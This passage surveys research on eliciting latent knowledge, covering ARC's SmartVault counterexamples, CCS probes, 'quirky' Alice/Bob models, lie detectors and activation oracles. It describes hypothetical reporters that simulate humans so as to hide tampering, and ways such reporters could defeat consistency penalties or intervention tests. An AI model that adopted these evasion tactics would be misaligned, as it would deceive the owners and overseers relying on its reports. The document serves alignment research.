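The most complicated penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose the actions have some harmless-looking property $X$, such as repeated access to one location in memory. The predictor has learned that $X$ can corrupt the camera, and puts the probability of tampering given $X$ at 49 per cent. A human viewer notices $X$ but misses its significance, and puts the probability at 1 per cent. Both put the probability that the vault stops the robber at 1 per cent.

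Among clips with $X$, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. In each of those clips, the human simulator has two explanations that seem equally likely to a viewer, and once it accepts one it has no need of the other. Over all clips with $X$, the reporters give these probabilities:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
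| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost exclude each other, though nothing in the world makes them do so. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent as the chance that the simulator reports both, but their other figures imply about half that. A penalty on correlations that have no basis in the world would favour the translator.

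A simulator could avoid the penalty by searching for groups of properties where its answers would show a suspicious correlation, then adjusting those answers in the opposite direction. To do this, it has to find where the human model is wrong. Running the full predictor would take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly better than the human's might reveal many of the same errors. If the human's net has size $N$, the intermediate model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, the simulator can run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a translator. ARC thought its general argument against consistency checks was far from conclusive.

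#### Rewards for compression

Consistency might also help shorten an honest reporter. The designers could specify a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. They could then search for a function that fits these facts instead of writing out one that detects diamonds in the predictor's state. A few such facts might be enough to pick out the right function, and the rest of what people know about diamonds would then follow as predictions. A simulator's description has to include all of that knowledge. The same approach could shorten the predictor's description, and the predictor and translator together might then be shorter than the predictor and simulator.

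A function for "people would believe there is a diamond here" also fits the facts, so the search has to exclude such functions, and someone must find a simple way to state that restriction. ARC hoped to learn the restriction through training instead of designing it by hand.

None of these proposals was a complete solution, but ARC's researchers thought several of them handled the simplest counterexamples, and they weren't sure that any fundamental difficulty remained. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

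### The prize entries

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to escape every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

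A popular suggestion was to reward reporters for being sensitive to the predictor's internal state. If two states forecast identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, only a translator's answers should differ. But a simulator can work out which worlds a viewer would think possible, use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one, and describe that world. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Proposals of this kind earned only honourable mentions. Specifying honest answering therefore takes more than requiring reports to depend on internal state beyond the observations.

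Many entrants proposed rewarding usefulness instead of sensitivity. They would train a second, computationally limited AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses were good. Random variation in the answers wouldn't help the second AI much, but the reporter could still help it by encoding information in its choice of words. If the designers removed that freedom, the reporter could encode the information in its answers to questions that no one can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

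Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that a small change in the predictor's state produces only a small change in the reporter's answers. In a series of robberies, for example, a screen showing fake footage might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The world and a translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "safe". However, a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly alters its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

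Other entrants tried to limit the information available to the reporter, for example by compressing the predictor's state until it held just enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. But the most efficient compression might be to run the human simulation first and keep only its conclusions, though ARC wasn't sure this would be computationally feasible. Others proposed recognising a simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. This fails if the simulator's computation is too scrambled for anyone to adapt it to another task.

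Abram Demski's entry used interventions, in which a person asks what would follow if the answer to some question had been different. The procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, reruns everything downstream, and checks whether the reporter's other answers now look plausible. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a human reasoning about that supposition. Altering the signal requires a much smaller change than realistically altering the diamond's state, so the procedure alters the signal, and the reporter's answers are all consistent.

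This is a problem for intervention tests that use the reporter's response to choose what to change. It would be less of a problem for a researcher who had already located the diamond's variable another way, for example by its effect on the predicted video.

Another group of winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, with each reporter a small modification of the one before it. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will remain so, because staying honest takes smaller updates than switching to dishonesty. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start with gliders and later add a cell-by-cell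 method that at first contributes only a little to its forecasts. A translator would immediately need a complete new dictionary for cells, and adding a human simulator for that part could be a smaller change. The resulting reporter would be honest about only part of the predictor's knowledge.

### Is honesty the natural outcome?

Most of these counterexamples work only if simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. They meet ARC's standard by showing that a method could fail for some conceivable predictor, but they don't show how often real networks resemble that predictor. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has to understand the situation anyway.

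*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) bases the optimistic argument on simplicity. Experiments have shown that gradient descent tends to fit simple functions first. If a language model already has a clear concept of the behaviour its developers want, adopting that behaviour may be a simpler way to fit the feedback than reproducing all the feedback's flaws. The paper cites experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and corrects some of the weaker model's mistakes. Some errors persist, however. For example, models tend to learn to agree with the user, because this is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward from flattered raters.

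This argument applies to honest answering only if the truth about a question is easy to read from the network's interior, and easier to read than the evaluator's opinion about that question. That may be true for many everyday questions, but it is an empirical claim about each network, and correct answers on all the checked questions can't confirm it.

### Telling the model who is judging

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to remove the persistent errors. Each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive, including the evaluator's flaws. In deployment, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. If this works, the model learns how answers depend on the evaluator and can apply what it learned to a better evaluator than any in training.

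Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by slant. They then tested the model with an "unbiased" label that it hadn't seen in training. On 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, it was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled labels. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0 per cent with the same unbiased instruction, though it refused more often. So the labels undid part of the damage from the slanted data. The automated grader came from the same model family as the system that wrote the training text, and the researchers treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

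The other experiment is closer to the question of honesty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Calling a wrong sum incorrect earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned $s$, a measure of the evaluator's suggestibility that varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. When trained with a label for suggestibility in the prompt and tested with that label set to zero, the model approved 21.6 per cent of wrong sums. When trained without labels, it approved 47.9 per cent, about the same as before training. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three did not.

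The rewards explain much of this. Since $s$ averages 1, a model without access to the label gets the same average reward for approving a wrong sum as for rejecting it, so the reward gives it no incentive to change. A model with access to the label gets more reward for answering honestly whenever $s$ is below 1, which is about half the time. Honest answers therefore already got the most reward from many of the evaluators in training, and the test with a label of zero required the model to extend that policy to a stricter evaluator. The SmartVault's owners don't have this advantage, because none of their evaluators, however strict, can detect the subtle tampering.

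ARC had considered a similar scheme among the prize entries, in which each piece of training data is labelled with a number showing which of a series of increasingly careful evaluators produced it. ARC worried that the model would learn what each numbered evaluator tends to say, and behave badly when given a number that the training process could never have produced. Harris and colleagues also discuss this possibility. They expect a model to be guided to some extent by a description of a hypothetical evaluator, but are uncertain. Their method depends on the network having a general concept of a good evaluator that is connected to the network's knowledge about the question.

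### Writing the reasoning down

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose language distinguishes what is true from what people would say. The system, Scientist AI, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Before training, a separate process rewrites most of the data as records of communication, in the form "author A wrote $x$". It uses the plain statement "$x$" only for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. When the data contain "author A wrote $x$", the system must include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations for why A wrote it.

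In this language, the two SmartVault reporters answer different questions. The human simulator gives the probability that a viewer would say the diamond is there, and the translator gives the probability that the diamond is there. A user could ask for either probability.

The design also requires some of the reasoning to be explicit. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, the predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over them to reach its answer. In the vault example, one statement might be "someone has frozen the camera's picture". The final answer depends on these probabilities, and training adjusts them together, so a plausible explanation that didn't support the answer would conflict with the system's other probabilities and raise its loss. The predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there are no intermediate statements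 to inspect.

The proposal assumes that the plain form of a statement keeps its intended meaning in areas where the training data contain almost nothing but human claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact can explain what many different sources say, so treating it as a fact should predict the data better than imitating each source. They call this an empirical premise that still needs validation. If it is false, the system might come to treat "$x$ is true" as meaning "a careful person would write $x$", which would make it a human simulator that phrases its output as fact. They specify what the rewriting process must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

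Their safety argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the factor to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. A human simulator gives reason to doubt both expectations. Its errors all fall where people would be fooled, so a single cause coordinates them, and it need not choose answers for their effects. If training favoured simulators for their simplicity, the factor could be large even though nobody had rewarded harm.

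Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial answer to the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer can bring out what the system can put into words, but the network may have other internal states that no statement expresses. Some of those states could be beliefs, depending on what makes an internal state a belief.

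## What makes an internal state the model's belief?

Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty relies on a diagram of the agent's beliefs, but a trained network doesn't come with one. To check whether an answer reports what the network believes, a researcher first has to say which activations hold the belief and why they count as holding it.

Christiano and colleagues wrote their report on latent knowledge without formally defining "knowledge", most likely because their method didn't need a definition. The breaker's predictors were imaginary, and the breaker could stipulate what they contained, so readers could agree that one of them "knows" about the tampering without agreeing on what knowledge is in general. With an actual network, researchers have to find out what its internal state represents.

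### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, poses the same problem for AI systems. He wants to work out a network's propositional attitudes from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. A proposition is something true or false, such as "the diamond is in the vault". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

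Much interpretability research finds concepts, which are only part of a belief. If the features for "diamond" and "stolen" are both active, the network may be representing that someone has stolen the diamond or that nobody has. Even a complete proposition isn't necessarily a belief. When the vault's AI considers a bad plan, it has to represent the theft that would follow, but it can do so without believing that any theft will happen. A reporter that mistook this supposition for a belief would raise a false alarm.

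Some people deny that AI systems believe anything, because they think belief requires a mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require one. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. Such attitudes seem enough for honest answering, since the vault's owners want to know what the system has worked out about the diamond, whether or not they think it has a mind.

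Chalmers also separates active judgements, which a network would hold in its activations, from stored beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A probe reads activations, so it may miss something the network could easily compute but hasn't computed on this input.

His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system would record an AI's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement (with probability 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody has such a logger, and he expects the programme to take decades.

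Most philosophical theories of why a state represents one proposition and not another appeal to one or both of two principles. The information principle is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, as certain neurons in the visual system represent edges. The use principle is that a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about. Researchers apply the information principle when they train a probe and the use principle when they alter an activation and watch the output. According to Chalmers, it is widely believed that neither principle is sufficient by itself.

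### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a researcher could apply to a particular state and the probe that decodes it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work well on it. You can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering to pay them a dollar if the one they pick happens, but a language model can't collect the dollar, and the offer may not affect its choice.

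Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and false ones wouldn't. Measuring accuracy therefore requires questions with settled answers, such as which city is the capital of France. Claims about free will or next decade's economy can't be used, although people would most like to ask about claims of this sort. But on settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth, including "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners".

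Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to roughly obey logic and the rules of probability. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should give about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". It should also work on compound sentences, and give the same probability to equivalent sentences, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should add up to one.

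Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on cities also works on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that this happens from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities depended on whether the statements were worded positively or negatively.

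Use requires the model to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella when going out in the rain. A researcher finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards "false". If the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead instead, this change is evidence of use.

### Looking for truth without labels

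In practice, researchers tended to rely on one standard at a time. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) chose coherence in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find what a model knows without telling the model or the probe which answers people consider correct. Training the probe without human labels at least keeps it from copying labellers' mistakes.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question $q$, such as "Are cats mammals?", it forms one text $x^+$ that ends with "Yes" and another $x^-$ that ends with "No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, they fit a linear probe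 that turns each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The fitting minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when one of the probabilities is small. If $p(x^+)=0.9$ and $p(x^-)=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give $0+0.25=0.25$. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy.

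Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA seems to have represented correct answers that it did not give, though the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the wrong answers in it, since according to a footnote, starting with correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

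Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no way to set up such a test. They also noted that the method works only if the model is evaluating the truth of the text as it reads, and that it wasn't clear when models do that.

### What else satisfies the loss?

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. Take a property $h(q)$ that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a film review mentions a dog. Define a probe by $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. The loss on each question is then

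$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0 ,$$

which is the lowest possible. A second theorem shows that someone can convert any CCS probe into one that gives arbitrary answers, without changing its loss (after a small correction to the loss formula).

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that fitting would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. Probes meant to detect whether a review was positive then did no better than chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

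Another version of the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of the review, with the opinion chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. A third, subtler version described Alice as someone who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without stating her opinion of the text itself. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies but remained accurate on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer with this prompt.

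Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the version with the stated opinion, the probe might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion as such. They still expect the problem to persist in methods that come after CCS, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent too, so adding more consistency conditions may not exclude them.

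The consistency conditions may not have contributed much. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" and finds the direction along which it varies most. It scored 70.1 per cent, almost as high as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, identifies its hidden assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent.

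Probes trained with labels had a different weakness. Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy in 2023 for a probe trained on true and false statements, but none of their statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). They recount in their follow-up paper on standards that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Training the probe on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. CCS also proved fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations. What these probes detected depended on how a sentence was worded, so it was a poor candidate for the model's belief.

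### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test whether a probe can find the truth when a model says something false, researchers need models that reliably say false things. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of twelve datasets. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as "34 + 25 = 69".

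In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a case where people can check a model only when the questions are easy and the model is answering truthfully. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

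Probes on early layers found little. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, even though the model's output didn't. In later layers, some probes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Someone using this method in practice couldn't tell which layers had switched, so Mallen and colleagues proposed using only the trusted questions to select the earliest layer whose performance above chance is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's.

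To summarise performance, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answering a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method was a labelled probe that took the activations for both possible answers as input. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling when only the name changed. When the questions were also harder than those in its training, it recovered 75 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

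CCS recovered 54 per cent in the harder test. Since it needs no labels, it should be able to train on every question, including ones people can't answer, but doing so reduced its score to 15 per cent. It did have one advantage over labelled probes, which was that it rarely switched to predicting Bob. (Mallen and colleagues also used these models to test anomaly detection, a different approach that flags suspicious answers without extracting the truth.)

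Results varied widely around these averages. The best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap on review sentiment but only 40 per cent on science questions. For one model, Mistral 7B, the researchers also varied the prompt wording across ten or more templates. The share recovered by CCS then fell from 67 per cent to zero, while the best labelled probe's share fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

This is good evidence that a network can represent the correct answer while giving a different one, and it shows that the probes weren't reading Bob's answer. But they may have been reading a state that represents what an informed person would say, rather than the model's own view. On these datasets an informed person's answers match the truth, because the researchers took the correct labels from arithmetic, reference data and human annotation. Probes reading either state would therefore get the same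 score on every question. The harder questions don't separate the two, because they involve things like smaller towns and larger numbers, and somebody knows the answers to all of them. Mallen and colleagues had to choose questions with known answers, because in a domain where experts struggle they would have had nothing to mark the probes against.

To separate the two states, an experimenter would need questions whose answers the model has worked out but informed people would get wrong, and another way to know the right answers. The subtly tampered clips in the SmartVault provide such questions.

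### Lie detectors in 2026

More recent work tries to determine whether a particular reply is a lie, which requires establishing what the model believed when it gave the reply. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labelled transcripts from Liars' Bench. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The study trains a separate probe for each of four open-weight models, then tests the probes on up to three other types of lie. Only one model has data for all three, so the design allows only a partial check on whether a probe detects lying in general.

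That definition is practical, but it treats the model's output when it hasn't been instructed to lie as its belief. A human simulator would therefore never count as a liar. It would answer that the diamond in the tampered clip is safe even without an instruction to deceive, so "safe" would count as its belief.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) went further to establish beliefs independently. It used 13 model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault), each of which holds a hidden belief and says the opposite. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and showed that the beliefs carried over to tasks outside training. Cooney then compared four detectors: a judge that reads the chain of thought, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and two activation probes.

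When models were simply prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the trained organisms, the probes and the output classifier did much worse. The judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies), but Cooney attributes part of this to having selected beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. One possible explanation for the drop is that a probe trained on prompted lies learns to recognise a model following an instruction to deceive, and a trained organism has no such instruction.

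Role-play causes a related difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight lie probes would flag the falsehoods or track the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers being compared came from the same character. This comparison is stricter because a probe can't score well just by detecting role-play.

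### Is an activation oracle a translator or a guesser?

Each of these probes answers a question chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary language. If it worked perfectly, people could ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault, so it is the closest thing to ARC's reporter that anyone has built for general use.

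Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it would read. The prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, after an early layer, they add an activation vector $v$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} .$$

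They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (including "Is this statement true?"), and requests for the words that came just before or after the activations.

The oracle might rely on text inversion, reconstructing the text that the target model was reading and then answering from its own knowledge. Given the activations for "penguins can fly", it could recover the sentence and label it false without using any information about whether the target model believes it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons that oracles are hard to evaluate.

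Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by giving a target model knowledge that the oracle lacked. They invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and fine-tuned copies of the target model on their biographies. They passed the oracle the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and the oracle had trained only on the original model. On the open-weight models, the oracle answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a model without oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent.

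Another test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

So oracles do sometimes extract information that isn't in the text, and text inversion can't be the whole explanation. But they also guess. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often gives wrong answers, and because they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty, it usually answers even when its confidence is low. A user can't tell from an answer whether the oracle extracted it or guessed.

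For honesty, the training data matter more than the error rate. In the examples with the question "Is this statement true?", people supplied the labels, and the statements are ones people can check. An oracle could fit these labels as a translator, by reading the target's own assessment of the statement, or as a simulator, by predicting what a fact-checker would say about it. The tests with secrets don't show which it does, because naming a hidden word requires identifying only a concept, not what the target believes. In a better test, researchers would train two copies of a model to believe opposite things about some matter, give both the same sentence, and check whether the oracle's verdict matches each copy's belief.

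### How the methods score

The table compares these methods with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Its entries summarise the tests described above, and other researchers might well grade some differently.

| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71% on average | Built in for yes/no pairs, but fragile under rewording | Transfers between tasks, but changes with the prompt | Not tested |
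| Labelled truth probes | Over 80%, falling to 40–60% with negations | Poor on negations | Direction varies with wording | Some edits on true-or-false questions |
| Probes on quirky models | AUROC 0.79 on Bob's hard questions | Little tested | Good from Alice to Bob, weaker from easy to hard | A brief test of effects on output |
| Lie probes | Sharp drop on models with verified hidden beliefs | Little tested | Many fail on role-play | Little tested |
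| Activation oracles | 14–35% on implanted facts | Little tested | One oracle handles many kinds of question | Not tested |

Coherence is easy to test, so the table should have fewer gaps for it. Models fine-tuned on implanted facts about people such as Maria Silva answered over 80 per cent of open questions about them correctly, but were close to chance when the same facts came up as yes-or-no questions. By the coherence standard, it is doubtful that the models believed those facts, so an oracle that failed to find them may not have made an error.

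Use is the least tested standard. In a simpler case, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used a probe to find activations that encoded the colour of the piece on each square. When they changed a square from black to white in the activations, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence of a real attitude than the probe alone could provide. The result was easy to interpret because the network's task is well understood. For a general language model, Herrmann and Levinstein point out, nobody understands the overall algorithm well enough to predict what a change of belief should do. Better information, for example, would help a model either inform people or deceive them, depending on whether it is truthful. Most existing tests are narrow. Marks and Tegmark, for example, altered the supposed truth direction and checked whether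 a model got worse at labelling statements true or false.

A test that examines only how a model answers questions would pass the wrong state. Suppose a model answers by consulting its estimate of what an informed person would say. That estimate is accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, and available for every subject. Editing it changes the model's answers, so it also meets the standard of use in such a test. In other tasks, though, the estimate should affect only what the model expects people to say and do, whereas if the vault's AI believes that the diamond is gone, that belief should affect its plans for protecting the diamond. Use across several kinds of task is therefore the standard most likely to distinguish a model's own beliefs from its estimate of what people believe, but Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests of it don't yet exist.

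All four standards also assume that some English sentence expresses each of the model's beliefs. Chalmers allows that there may be propositions that no human sentence expresses, and thinks a thought log might need new notation to record them.

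## What is the honest answer when the model's concepts differ from ours?

Some human sentences express only part of a model's belief. Suppose it is 1763 and the vault holds a lump of jade. Nobody yet knows that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but the predictor represents them separately. It forecasts that a certain plan will turn the vault's jadeite into nephrite. The owners ask whether the jade will still be there. "Yes" is a fair translation of the forecast, but it omits the only change, and the owners may find out later that they cared about jadeite.

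This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and those people use to ask about it. The direct translator needed a function from the predictor's variables to each human variable. Such a function exists for jade, but it loses information. In other cases, several functions may be equally defensible, or none may exist.

### How far apart the concepts might be

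In the usual example, people think about rigid bodies and fluids, while an AI might represent only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch easy to analyse but don't expect it in practice. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, for instance by forecasting society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to individuals. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher or lower. They point out that large language models contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't.

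Evidence suggests that older language models' concepts differ mildly from ours. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes classifiers trained on the internal states of two such models, BERT and ELMo. Each classifier had to make a yes-or-no decision using subclasses that nobody had labelled. Some of the resulting subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a split between large and small numbers, were absent from the standard human labels. People understand that split immediately, so a translator would have little trouble with it.

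A harder case is a model whose best account of the world has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code for our universe by aliens who are simulating it. People might need years to find the part of the code that corresponds to a chair, but the match might seem obvious once they found it. The researchers weren't satisfied with that hope. They wanted a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model, but they didn't have one.

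### Narrow elicitation

They responded with a weaker requirement, narrow elicitation, under which the reporter has to answer only questions that already make sense to people and that would have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood the situation. It doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or mention events that people have no way to ask about. By this standard, "yes" would probably be an acceptable answer to the question about the jade.

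When people watch footage of a diamond on a pedestal, they have a causal history in mind: someone put the diamond there, nobody moved it, and a working camera recorded it. The reporter must at least distinguish this history from any other that would produce the same footage, such as one in which the camera points at a picture. Christiano and colleagues give similar examples for footage of happy people, who might be automata, actors, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. In each alternative, things look normal only because someone deliberately made them look that way. The reporter doesn't have to describe what happened instead. It may even say "it happened by chance", provided it doesn't endorse the ordinary history.

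In the first of Christiano and colleagues' border cases, an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should say "yes", even though the AI has no variable for a lasting object. If someone secretly swapped it for an identical chair, it is clearly wrong to say that it's the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Someone might also replace the chair piece by piece within the minute, like the ship of Theseus. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the result is the "same" chair, but it is still clearly wrong to say that nothing happened to it.

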